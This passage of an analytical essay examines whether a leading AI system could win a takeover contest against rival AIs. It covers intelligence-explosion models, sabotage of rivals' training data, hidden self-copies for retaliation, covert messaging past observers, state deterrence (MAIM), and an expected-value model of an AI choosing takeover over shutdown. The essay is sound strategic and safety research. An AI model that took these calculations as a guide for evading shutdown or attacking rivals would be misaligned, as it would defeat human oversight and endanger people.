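| Faster than exponential | 1.20 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Slower than exponential | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.13 |

An observer would have trouble telling these cases apart for most of the first two years. The faster curve would then separate from the others within a few months and reach infinity in month 24.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that this last step is harder than recent economic models suggest. Ability can go to infinity in a finite time only if the generation time, the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. If training a new model always takes months, growth may be faster than exponential, but ability will not reach infinity in a finite time.

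However, a leader doesn't need infinite ability to win. Suppose each generation takes three months, and successive generations multiply ability by 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year, the leader has 1,024 times its starting ability, while a rival one generation behind has 64 times. The leader is then 16 times as capable as the rival, and a generation later it would be 32 times as capable. Ord's result is good evidence against the most extreme scenarios, but it doesn't rule out a decisive lead.

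*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the feedback with a number much like Yudkowsky's *k*. It is the gain that better AI brings to later research, multiplied by the share of that gain that survives testing and training, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number is 1.5, the effect of a small extra improvement can grow by at most 50 percent per development cycle, however much research a company does. With a six-month cycle, a small lead would need at least six months to grow by 50 percent.

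Burtsev then compares scenarios that differ only in the strength of the feedback. The time from broadly human-level AI to superintelligence is 72 years with no feedback, about 12 years with weak feedback and less than six months with the strongest. A four-month lag is trivial in the first two cases, but in the last the leader would complete most of the transition before its rival began. These times are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to show different kinds of behaviour and nobody has measured the real one.

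In all his cases, progress slows again as the easier discoveries run out. The second system then has a chance to catch up, if it has survived. So a lead might be decisive only for a limited period, and a leader that delayed its attack could miss that period.

### What a single winner would need

Millidge, who doubts that one AI will take over, thinks a single winner would have to meet several conditions at once. Its competitors must be well behind in time or resources. Its ability must double in much less time than it takes them to catch up, each round of improvement must bring a substantial gain, and later rounds must not become too much harder. It must also turn its intelligence into power before the next project completes the same process.

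His first reason for doubt is that training a successor commonly takes three to six months, so a company with a four-month lead might complete one round of improvement, or none, before its rival started. Yudkowsky expected rounds lasting seconds to hours, partly because he assumed an AI could think at roughly the clock speed of a processor. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens (pieces of words) per second, which is millions of times slower.

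Hardware is another limit, because even a brilliant AI would have to wait months or years for people to build power stations, data centres and chip factories. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple extreme case. Suppose ability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic quality, whichever is smaller. With both at 10, ability is 100. If AI researchers raise algorithmic quality to 1,000, ability stays at 100 until someone supplies more chips. A rival with more hardware could then overtake a leader with better algorithms. The real relationship is probably less rigid, but there is evidence that recent improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones.

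Millidge also expects diminishing returns. Developers have had to multiply the resources they put into training to get each further reduction in a model's errors. Progress in algorithms has been fairly steady, but the number of people working on it has grown quickly, which suggests that each discovery now takes more work. He offers Moore's law as a possible exception, since chips kept improving exponentially and, as far as he knows, the industry's spending and staff did not grow at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found diminishing returns in semiconductors too, so the exception is doubtful.

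These reasons all assume that companies will keep improving AI roughly as they do now. Millidge concedes that a future system might learn new skills while it works, as people do, without anyone training a successor. Developers can also improve the software around a model much faster than the model itself. If either method brought large gains, a four-month lead could contain hundreds of rounds of improvement. He is unsure how far this could go, and points out that attempts to teach people to think better have had disappointing results.

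The leader would also need a fast way to use its advantage. Millidge thinks winning elections or buying up the world's computing power would take longer than a few months. A cyberattack looks quicker. The leader could delete its rivals' models, or insert small errors into their code and training data so that their systems got worse for no obvious reason. It might also publish false research results to mislead them. Millidge thinks cyber conflict generally favours the defender, but suspects a superintelligence would be very good at attacking.

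Millidge's conditions also imply that even a company that can't win the race can make a takeover by the leader less likely by staying close behind. A company that slowed down for safety would then help the leader, unless the leader slowed down too. But every company could use this argument to justify racing, and the race might leave all of them with misaligned systems.

### When rivals can combine

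A leading system that can't strike immediately might still win by outgrowing the others, unless they ally against it, as Millidge expects. Whether such an alliance could succeed depends on how quickly the systems' abilities are growing.

Suppose four rivals are each four months behind the leader and can combine their abilities without loss. If ability doubles every year, each rival has 79 percent of the leader's ability, so together they have more than three times as much as the leader. If ability doubles every month, each has a sixteenth, and together they have only a quarter. The two sides are equal when ability doubles every two months. In practice, coordination would use up some of the rivals' strength, so ability would have to double more slowly than that for them to match the leader.

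Faster-than-exponential growth could close the opportunity suddenly. In the table above, four rivals together would have twice the leader's ability in month 20 but only 80 percent of it in month 23, so they would be too late if they spent those three months negotiating.

The rivals could also respond too late even while they were still stronger than the leader. Suppose the leader's attack takes 30 days. The rivals need 10 days to notice it, 15 to agree on a response and 10 to carry it out, so the leader wins five days before they are ready. Secret sabotage would make a late response more likely, because each victim might blame its own engineers. A system that has not finished its takeoff adds little to a coalition, however capable it might become later.

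More rivals make the leader's task harder in one respect. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that the leader has to beat every one of them in time, and may have to divide its resources between several attacks. If it has an 80 percent chance of defeating each of four rivals, and the chances are independent, it has only a 41 percent chance of defeating them all. But a flaw in software that all four use would make the chances far from independent, and could let the leader disable them all at once.

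Millidge thinks that if growth slows before anyone has won, coalitions of roughly equal strength could balance each other for a long time. But a leader might win later without destroying anyone. If it could stop its rivals from launching spacecraft, it would eventually own nearly everything outside the solar system. It would have to keep blocking them for thousands or perhaps millions of years, until its own colonies were secure, which would give them plenty of time to organise.

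### How far apart the leading developers are

Public evidence suggests that the leading developers have been close in capability. On LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote on anonymous answers from different models, xAI, Google and OpenAI all held first place at some point in 2025. Openly available models have sometimes followed within months. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download, which achieved comparable results on mathematics and coding tests.

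These examples are evidence against a large jump that only one company can make, but much weaker evidence about the lag in the LAD model. People on a leaderboard vote for answers they like, and a model could win those votes without being any better at AI research or cyberattack. Copying a kind of model that somebody has shown to work is also easier than building the first one.

Release dates can also hide who is ahead. Suppose company A finishes a model in January and uses it privately until July, while company B finishes an equally good one in March and releases it in April. The public would think B was three months ahead, although A was actually two months ahead and had been using its model for research since January. A company would have more reason than usual to keep a model private if it suspected the model was dangerous or extremely useful for building the next one, so the leads that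 matter most are the hardest for outsiders to see.

Developers hire from the same pool of researchers and buy similar chips, which leaves few obvious sources for a secret lead. Burtsev models three laboratories that keep most of their discoveries to themselves, where one gets slightly more out of its own AI than the others. The gap between them gradually widens. He also models three laboratories that share most of their improvements. Together they sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone, and they get from human-level AI to superintelligence in under three years, compared with about six for the closed laboratories. Very fast progress is therefore possible without any one laboratory pulling ahead, and outsiders could easily mistake it for the start of a takeover.

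### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI now does a substantial part of the work of building AI. In September 2026, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and 20 other researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They cite figures from Anthropic, whose AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Both reports come from companies describing their own products, and the tasks AI completes may not be the ones that were holding up progress.

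Cunningham and colleagues, who also published in September, asked what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. By their rough estimate, each one-point gain in a model's score would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. The extra research would then make algorithms about 15 percent more efficient, just enough to raise the next model's score by another point. If the productivity gain is smaller, each point leads to less than one further point, and the effect fades.

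They think the present figure is about 9 percent a point at most. Engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude, the company's AI model, made them four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero, and a fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2 to 4 percent a point over the same 16 points. To reach 15 percent a point, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold.

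The threshold is uncertain too. The calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times. At that rate, if nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below Anthropic's 9 percent. But the amount of AI labour in research may have grown much faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The paper is good evidence that nobody can yet rule out a self-sustaining acceleration, but it is weaker evidence that none has begun.

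An acceleration could also stop soon after it started. Suppose training a model has two necessary stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can greatly improve only the second. Even if the second stage came to need no computing power at all, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks where it can check the result quickly, such as making code run faster, and less with finding entirely new designs. This could produce a brief burst of progress that ends when nearly all the remaining computing power goes to the stage AI can't improve.

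They also think AI may advance quickly in software and mathematics before it does so in messier kinds of work. Even this narrow acceleration could be dangerous in a contest between AI systems, because finding and using flaws in a rival's software is much closer to programming than to running a factory. It might make attacks faster without giving the attacker the means to survive alone. It could also speed up repairs, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

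Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors are more worried about what would happen after full automation. A Chinese news report by Dong Jing (董静), *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, summarises their calculation. One leading company's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the few thousand people in a leading laboratory today. Studies of three areas of AI research suggest that a 1 percent increase in research effort eventually brings an improvement of roughly 1.2 to 1.9 percent. If AI took over all the research and these returns continued, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's progress would take about five weeks.

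Combined with the LAD model, this estimate shows why the length of the lag is hard to predict. Suppose the second company is now 120 days behind. If it goes through the same stages 120 days after the leader and learns nothing from it, the lag stays at 120 days, which at ten times the speed equals more than three years of today's progress. If enough of the leader's ideas leak out that the second company is never more than 120 days of today's progress behind, it can catch up in 12 days. With an attack time of 30 days and a defence time of 3, the leader wins in the first case, but the second system survives in the second. Kokotajlo missed this distinction in his original argument about technological leads, and it may matter more than the exact speed of progress.

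The estimate could easily be too high. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, the researchers accept that hardware shortages, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent the acceleration. But they warn that a small lead could grow into a decisive advantage for a company or state, and that even the prospect of such an advantage could start an international conflict.

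### What would change the estimate

For now, a lead of a few months doesn't look decisive by itself. Claude's 16-point gain took about a year and a half, so four months at that rate would add about 3.5 points. If each point raises research productivity by 9 percent, a company four months ahead would be about 35 percent more productive at research than its rival. That is a valuable business advantage, but far smaller than a sixteenfold difference in ability.

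Shorter development cycles would be a strong reason to revise this view. If a company could train a much better successor in two weeks, a four-month lead would give it time for about eight rounds of improvement. It would also be worrying if new models raised research productivity by more than 15 percent per ECI point, especially if experiments confirmed it. A company could test this by giving some teams the new model and others the old one, then comparing their progress. Employees' guesses about their own productivity are much weaker evidence.

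The time the second company takes to match the leader's best internal system is a better test of whether a lead would be decisive than the speed of progress in public models. More staff and more chips can speed up public models without any self-sustaining feedback. If the time to catch up grew from four months to six and then nine over three generations, a single winner would become more likely, even if the public leaderboards still looked close. If it fell from four months to two while research was speeding up, that would suggest that ideas were spreading faster than the leader could use them. Outsiders can't measure this today, but they might be able to if governments adopted the proposals of Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors, which include placing auditors inside the leading companies and requiring reports on how much research AI does and how fast it is progressing.

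Tests of attack and defence would also help. Researchers could give an advanced system a copy of a rival developer's network and measure how long it takes to break in and disable every copy of the model there. They could then have a system four months older find and repair the same weaknesses. If the attack took two days and the repairs took three weeks, a lead of months would be far more than the attacker needed. If the attack took three weeks and the repairs took two days, the attacker would need a lead of at least 19 days.

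## Whether powerful systems could deter one another

An AI system that survives its rival's head start still has to give the rival a reason not to attack. In the simple version of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's Lag-Attack-Defence model, the leading system always attacks. They extend the model so that the leading system attacks only if it expects to do better than by leaving its rival alone.

### When an attack is worth the risk

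Let *V* be the value of victory to the attacker, *F* the value of a failed attack and *N* the value of not attacking. If *p* is its confidence of winning, an attack is worth *pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* on average. This is more than *N* when

*p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*).

In an example with invented numbers, a system values victory at 100, peace at 50 and a failed attack at −100. It should then attack only if it is more than 75 percent confident of winning. If it instead values a failed attack at 40, only slightly below peace, the threshold falls to 17 percent. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than peace, any chance of winning is enough to justify attacking.

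A failed attack could bring retaliation, or the loss of trade if each system makes things the other needs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more to most systems than peace, and conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. This is less convincing for a system whose goal needs few resources. If victory were worth only 60 to such a system, with peace still at 50 and failure at −100, it would need a chance of success above 94 percent to prefer attacking. Capping the value an AI can place on any outcome would therefore make war less likely, and could also prevent doomsday blackmail.

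The other system, the laggard, has a simpler choice. Having no defence when the attack comes is about as bad as having one that fails, so the laggard should build a defence even if it will probably be too late. It could attack the leader instead, but because it started later, this works only if the leader's defence takes longer to build than the lag and the laggard's attack combined. With a 60-day lag and a 30-day attack, the attack would work only if the leader needed more than 90 days to build its defence. While preparing the attack, the laggard would have no defence of its own.

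### Not knowing who is ahead

A system may not know whether it is ahead of its rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this uncertainty favours defence, because a system that prepares an attack while it is behind may be destroyed before the attack is ready.

For example, suppose the leader's attack has a 60 percent chance of beating the laggard's defence. A successful attack is worth 100 to the attacker, a failed attack is worth 40, peace and a successful defence are each worth 50, and destruction is worth −100. A system that knows it is ahead attacks, because attacking is worth 76 on average and peace is worth only 50. Now suppose the system thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind, and expects the leader to attack if it is behind. It then defends, because preparing a defence is worth 5 on average and preparing an attack is worth −12.

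But uncertainty stops helping if attacks are too likely to succeed. If the leader's attack had a 95 percent chance of success, a system that was behind would probably be destroyed whatever it did, so it might as well attack in the hope that it was ahead. In this example, attacking becomes the better choice when the leader's chance of success passes about 76 percent.

Having more rivals also favours defence, because an attacker has to beat all of them and each of them might attack it. For example, a leader might attack only if it had at least a 75 percent chance of winning. If it had an 80 percent chance of beating any one rival, it would attack a single rival but not two, because its chance of beating both would be only 64 percent if the chances were independent.

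Secrecy about capabilities might therefore keep the peace. Political scientists usually expect the opposite, since rivals that know each other's strength can more easily agree on terms. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein attribute the difference to their model's assumption that AIs can't bargain.

### Retaliation by hidden copies

The extended model still leaves out retaliation by a defeated system's hidden copies. Suppose A is certain to destroy B's main system, but retaliation would reduce the value of A's victory from 100 to −100. If the chance of retaliation is *r*, attacking is worth 100 − 200*r* to A, which is less than the 50 it gets from peace when *r* exceeds 25 percent. B's copies can therefore deter A even if they would probably fail to retaliate. If A has a 90 percent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, three copies are enough, because there is a 27 percent chance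 that at least one survives.

However, a surviving copy of a model's weights can do nothing until it has enough chips and electricity to run. B might instead leave behind a much smaller program that would use a flaw in A's power supply to shut A down. But A could repair that flaw during a routine update without ever learning that B was relying on it, whereas an enemy's software update would not disable a missile in a submarine.

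B must also convince A that the copies exist without revealing where they are. The Soviet Union knew that the United States had missile submarines, even when it could not find them. A hidden copy of B could send A a message signed with B's secret key. This would show that the sender had the key, but not that it could do any damage, and A would expect B to bluff.

A may also doubt that the copies would really retaliate. Revenge would not restore B's main system, and a surviving copy might serve B's goals better by staying hidden or making a deal with A. B could address this doubt by programming the copies to retaliate automatically. The Soviet Union did something similar with Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if a nuclear attack killed the country's leaders. Automatic retaliation makes a threat more believable, but a technical fault, such as a broken cable, could then start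 a war.

Finally, the attacker must have something to lose. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for deterrence between states, one of which is that the party to be deterred responds to what it stands to gain or lose. American and Soviet leaders wanted to live and had countries to protect. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next week with a successor that has different goals may lose nothing by attacking today.

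### Knowing who attacked, and what counts as an attack

Nuclear deterrence also depended on each side recognising an attack and knowing where it came from. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that states competing over AI could not count on doing either. An AI could imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns, and a swarm of autonomous programs might have no clear operator to punish.

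If two AI systems, A and B, were in a standoff and something damaged A, B would be the obvious suspect, although the cause could still be a human hacker or an ordinary fault. With a third system, C could attack A in B's style and let the other two fight. Cold War strategists called a war provoked by a third party in this way a catalytic war.

Two systems could also plan an attack together without the third noticing. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI agents can hide messages inside ordinary ones, so an observer who reads everything they send might still be unable to tell a plot from normal conversation. The paper presents many such threats as possible but not yet widely observed. If this threat is real, A could not be sure that B was innocent even if B let A read all its messages.

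It is also hard to say what should trigger retaliation. A nuclear explosion or the sudden loss of a data centre is unmistakable, but B might instead plant small errors in A's training data that slow A's progress by a further 1 percent each month. No single month's damage would justify a war, yet after two years A would be progressing 21 percent more slowly. Wildeford and Delaney call the general difficulty "salami slicing", because one side takes what it wants in steps that are each too small to fight over.

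But a standoff can survive covert sabotage. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other and armed each other's enemies, partly because neither would start a nuclear war over this. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotage each other's AI projects in secret, which slows both projects but does not stop them. The players are people, so these exercises are weak evidence about what AI systems would tolerate.

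### Deciding at machine speed

A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, so leaders have very little time to decide whether a warning is real. An AI could consider its options much faster than a president. But it might still have to wait for the facts, for example if someone had to visit a substation to find out whether a storm or an attack had cut the power.

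Faster systems may also have more chances to make mistakes. If two systems have ten ambiguous incidents a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war, the annual risk is about 1 percent. If they have 1,000 incidents a year, the chance per incident has to fall to 1 in 100,000 to keep the annual risk the same.

The best protection is a second strike that does not have to be quick. B can take a day to investigate if its copies will probably survive whatever A does, but it has to decide within a minute if A could destroy them all in that time.

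### When the balance changes suddenly

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that a completed defence stops all later attacks, and that the systems' first interaction settles the outcome. But in a standoff, each system would have to reconsider whether to attack after every upgrade. A new method of finding a system's hidden copies could, within days, remove its ability to retaliate. A new missile takes years to build and test, and the other side usually has warning.

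Even the prospect of such a discovery could start a war. Suppose B thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A will soon be able to destroy it safely, and that A will then do so. Peace is now worth −10 to B instead of 50. Victory is still worth 100 and failure −100, so B should attack if it is more than 45 percent confident of winning, whereas before it needed to be more than 75 percent confident.

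Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the balance between states would change so abruptly. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, and he thinks many of its benefits will take years to appear. A new material, for instance, has to be tested and manufactured before an army can use it. This is a good reason to doubt that superweapons will appear overnight, but a weaker reason to doubt sudden changes in a contest fought largely with software, which doesn't have to be made in a factory.

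### Attack and defence in cyberspace

Attackers may lose their early advantage in cyberspace as both sides invest more, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that some researchers are more sceptical that attackers have a general advantage. Researchers agree more strongly that AI developers are poorly protected today. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call security at most AI laboratories remarkably lax.

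But stealing a model is much easier than eliminating it, because a thief needs to break into only one site that stores it, while eliminating it requires reaching every copy. Suppose a model is stored at ten sites and an attacker has a 70 percent chance of breaking into each. If the chances are independent, the attacker will almost certainly get into at least one site but has only about a 3 percent chance of getting into all ten. Poor security today is therefore not good evidence that one AI could disarm another.

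The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, but MIRI notes that it probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. An attack on AI hardware could be similarly incomplete, because different organisations run different equipment and their staff could switch off the power once they noticed something wrong. Switching off the power would save the chips, but it would also stop the AI from running, which might be all the attacker needed if it planned to do something else in the next few hours.

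All this evidence comes from people attacking systems that other people built and defended. An AI that is better at finding flaws in its rival's software should also be better at finding flaws in its own, so high scores on hacking tests would not by themselves show that attackers were gaining the advantage. The balance would also depend on how quickly each side could install repairs. An AI might fix its own code in minutes, but the old control equipment in a power station could take months to replace. Two AIs might then be unable to hurt each other directly but still able to cut off the electricity that they and people depend on.

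### One system that is not deterred

A standoff lasts only while every party in it prefers peace. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, starts with a simpler contest between one AI and the people who can shut it down. The AI receives a reward of 1 in each period while it is running. People shut it down with probability *p* in each period, and it multiplies the value of rewards by γ for each period it has to wait for them. If it cooperates, it expects a total of

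1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

If it takes over, it pays a one-off cost *C* and loses that period's reward, but nobody can shut it down afterwards. It then expects

γ / (1 − γ) − *C*.

If γ is 0.99 and *p* is 1 percent, cooperation is worth about 50 and a takeover is worth 99 − *C*, so the AI gains by taking over if *C* is below about 49 periods of reward. An AI with a γ of 0.5 cares much less about the future and would cooperate even if it had a 50 percent chance of being shut down in each period.

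Saklakov then argues that there is no stable peace if the AI would lose nothing by fighting, because people who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first, and it will expect them to. He conjectures, without proof, that the same holds for a group of AIs, so that a single one with nothing to lose by seizing power "could" destabilise the system. He then restates the conjecture as a much stronger claim, that every equilibrium would involve some conflict.

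The model also assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so it omits most of the effects of deterrence. If a failed attempt meant permanent shutdown and *C* were 1, the patient AI in the example would need a chance of success above about 52 percent to justify an attempt. Rivals that could retaliate might lower that chance or increase what the AI would lose by attacking. A misaligned AI can therefore remain peaceful in a standoff, as long as its rivals keep an attack from being worth the risk.

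The conjecture is more persuasive as a warning about having many systems. Suppose each system has a 5 percent chance in a given year of being in a position where attacking looks worthwhile. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one system will be in that position is 14 percent with three systems and 40 percent with ten. Additional rivals make each attack less likely to succeed, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue, but each rival is also another system that might misjudge its chances.

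### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States might try to prevent a dangerous AI from being finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version of this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world with AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it is complete. Each state expects this, so none should make such a bid. The paper argues that sabotage is easy enough that something like MAIM already exists.

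The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder. A rival might begin by secretly spoiling training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or threaten wider hostilities. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also includes the energy infrastructure that AI training needs among the possible targets. Hendrycks gives thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line that would justify sabotage. A rival would have reason to fear such a project because its owners might use a superintelligence to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it.

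Critics doubt that states could agree on such a line or tell when someone had crossed it. MIRI expects AI to speed up AI research gradually, so there may be no obvious moment for a rival to attack. It adds that a model built for ordinary programming may also be good at AI research, and that developers can greatly improve it after training. A line drawn at full automation might leave almost no time to respond.

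Foreign governments would also have to detect a rival's progress. The main objection to the plan in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is that they might not be able to. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers might spread training across many sites or put data centres underground. Even if a government could count a rival's chips, it might not be able to tell how capable the resulting AI was. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs the inspections to detect.

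Poor information could lead a state to attack too early. Suppose Chinese intelligence estimates that an American project will finish in 6 to 18 months, and that sabotage would take two months. To be safe, China has to begin by month four, when the project may still be 14 months from completion. Mazarr, one of MAIM's critics at the research institute RAND, fears a hair-trigger balance in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. He adds that a state could block its rival's attack if it had already reached superintelligence.

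The threat may not be believable either. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, so China might decide that sabotage is too dangerous. They also point out that governments currently see training an AI as normal but would see bombing a data centre as an outrage.

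MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project, since developers could restore a saved version of the model and move the work to other machines. But MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which means persuading an opponent that its plan will fail. If sabotage can't ensure failure, states may turn to deterrence by punishment and threaten things unrelated to AI, which is more likely to escalate.

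Delay could still be valuable. If sabotage destroyed two months of work every three months, a one-year project would take three years. That might be enough for Hendrycks and Khoja's aim of holding off a destabilising project for some years while states build a more reliable system. They argue that even a state determined to continue would have to spend money and staff on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal the state's intentions.

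Hendrycks and Khoja also think the critics judge MAIM too much by the standards of nuclear retaliation. MAIM relies on attacking a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't need a second strike. It also doesn't need attribution, because a state may abandon a project if it expects sabotage, no matter who is responsible. That argument holds for stopping the project, but attribution still matters afterward, because the victim may blame and attack the wrong country.

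Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact red line. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has yet used a cyberattack to take down its power grid. They add that in most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They say the danger of misjudgement comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They may be right about that, but a policy of attacking early still makes each misjudgement more dangerous.

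Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite policy. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would disperse and protect its own so that an attack would achieve little. He says MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on forces that could survive a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making AI projects more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that heavily protected projects would cause panic.

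Which policy is better depends largely on whether the first superintelligence would give its owner control of the world. If it would, protecting data centres helps the leader build it first, and rivals have good reason to attack before the protection is in place. If progress is as gradual and uneven as Mazarr expects, neither side urgently needs to stop the other, and protecting their projects makes both feel safer.

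### How this differs from deterrence between AI systems

In MAIM, governments threaten to disable one another's AI. In a standoff between AI systems, the target already exists and can retaliate. It would probably see an attempt to disable it much as a government would see an attempt to kill its leaders and destroy its army, so there might be no milder steps available before all-out conflict.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is feasible because frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Running a finished model generally takes much less hardware than training it. An AI that was easy to sabotage during training could therefore be hard to eliminate a month later, once it had copied itself to many smaller sites. The states would then have lost their chance to stop it, and the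 AI might be gaining its own ability to survive an attack and retaliate.

AI systems could still use part of the idea. If training a successor still needed a large and visible data centre, A and B could each threaten to sabotage any successor the other tried to train. This might prevent the sudden jumps in capability that make a standoff dangerous. But A would have to tell a routine upgrade from a bid for dominance, as governments must under MAIM, and B would have a strong incentive to present a bid for dominance as a routine upgrade.

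## Whether capable systems would bargain instead of fight

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an AI system can only attack its rival or leave it alone. Real rivals can also make a deal. If AI systems can too, they might not fight even when attacking would be better than doing nothing, because there may be a deal that both sides would prefer to war.

### Why war is a puzzle

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why they don't agree on a similar outcome in advance and avoid the losses from fighting.

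Say A and B both want a prize worth 100. Each would win a war half the time, and each would lose 10 from the fighting whether it won or not. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10, or 40, to each side. If they split the prize so that A gets between 40 and 60, neither does worse than it would in a war. More generally, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and the two sides lose *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> from the fighting, then neither does worse than in a war as long as A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

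Some deals are better than war for both sides even if one side is much stronger. Suppose A and B are competing for something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If A had a 90 percent chance of winning, war would be worth 80 to A and nothing to B, so both would prefer a deal that gave A 90 and B 10. Baliga and Sjostrom note that the balance of power is therefore not enough to explain war. It does affect the terms of the deal, and a weak AI system might have to accept very little in return for peace.

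Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational rivals might fight instead of bargaining. They may have private information and an incentive to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. He thought a prize nobody could divide might also lead to war, but doubted this happened often.

### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each values war at 60, and no split can satisfy both. In this example, there is no acceptable split whenever their two estimates add up to more than 120 percent.

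Fearon argues that rational rivals with the same information should make the same estimate of who would win a war, so if their estimates differ, each must know something the other doesn't. They could avoid war by sharing what they know, but each wants a good deal, so a weak side has a reason to claim that it is strong. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing.

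War can also break out when the two sides agree about their chances of winning. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and both know that each would have an even chance of winning everything in a war. War would do A 10 units of damage. A doesn't know whether it would do B 10 or 30, but thinks 30 is 60 percent likely. If A offers 41, B will accept in either case, and A will keep 59. If A offers only 21, B will accept if war would do it 30 units of damage, and A will keep 79. Otherwise B will fight, and A will get 40 on average. The low offer is worth about 63 to A on average, so A makes it and accepts a 40 percent chance of war.

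A threat is more convincing if a bluffer would be unwilling to make it. States sometimes mobilise troops for this reason, although doing so can make war more likely. An AI system could prove its strength by switching off its rival's cooling for one minute, but the rival might think a full attack had begun.

Some kinds of strength disappear when a rival learns about them. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, most European observers expected Russia to win easily. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once, partly because its intelligence was much better than Russia's. Japan might have won better terms by explaining this to Russia, but Russia could then have prepared for the attack. AI systems could face this problem often, because a system that proves it has found a flaw in its rival's software also helps the rival fix the flaw.

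Test scores might not be enough to predict who would win a war. Goldstein, writing about war between AIs and people, points out that there is no obvious way to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning, and that the first such war would have no precedent. Both problems would remain if the two sides were AIs.

Even a good account of why bargaining fails might not predict particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

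### Prizes that nobody can divide

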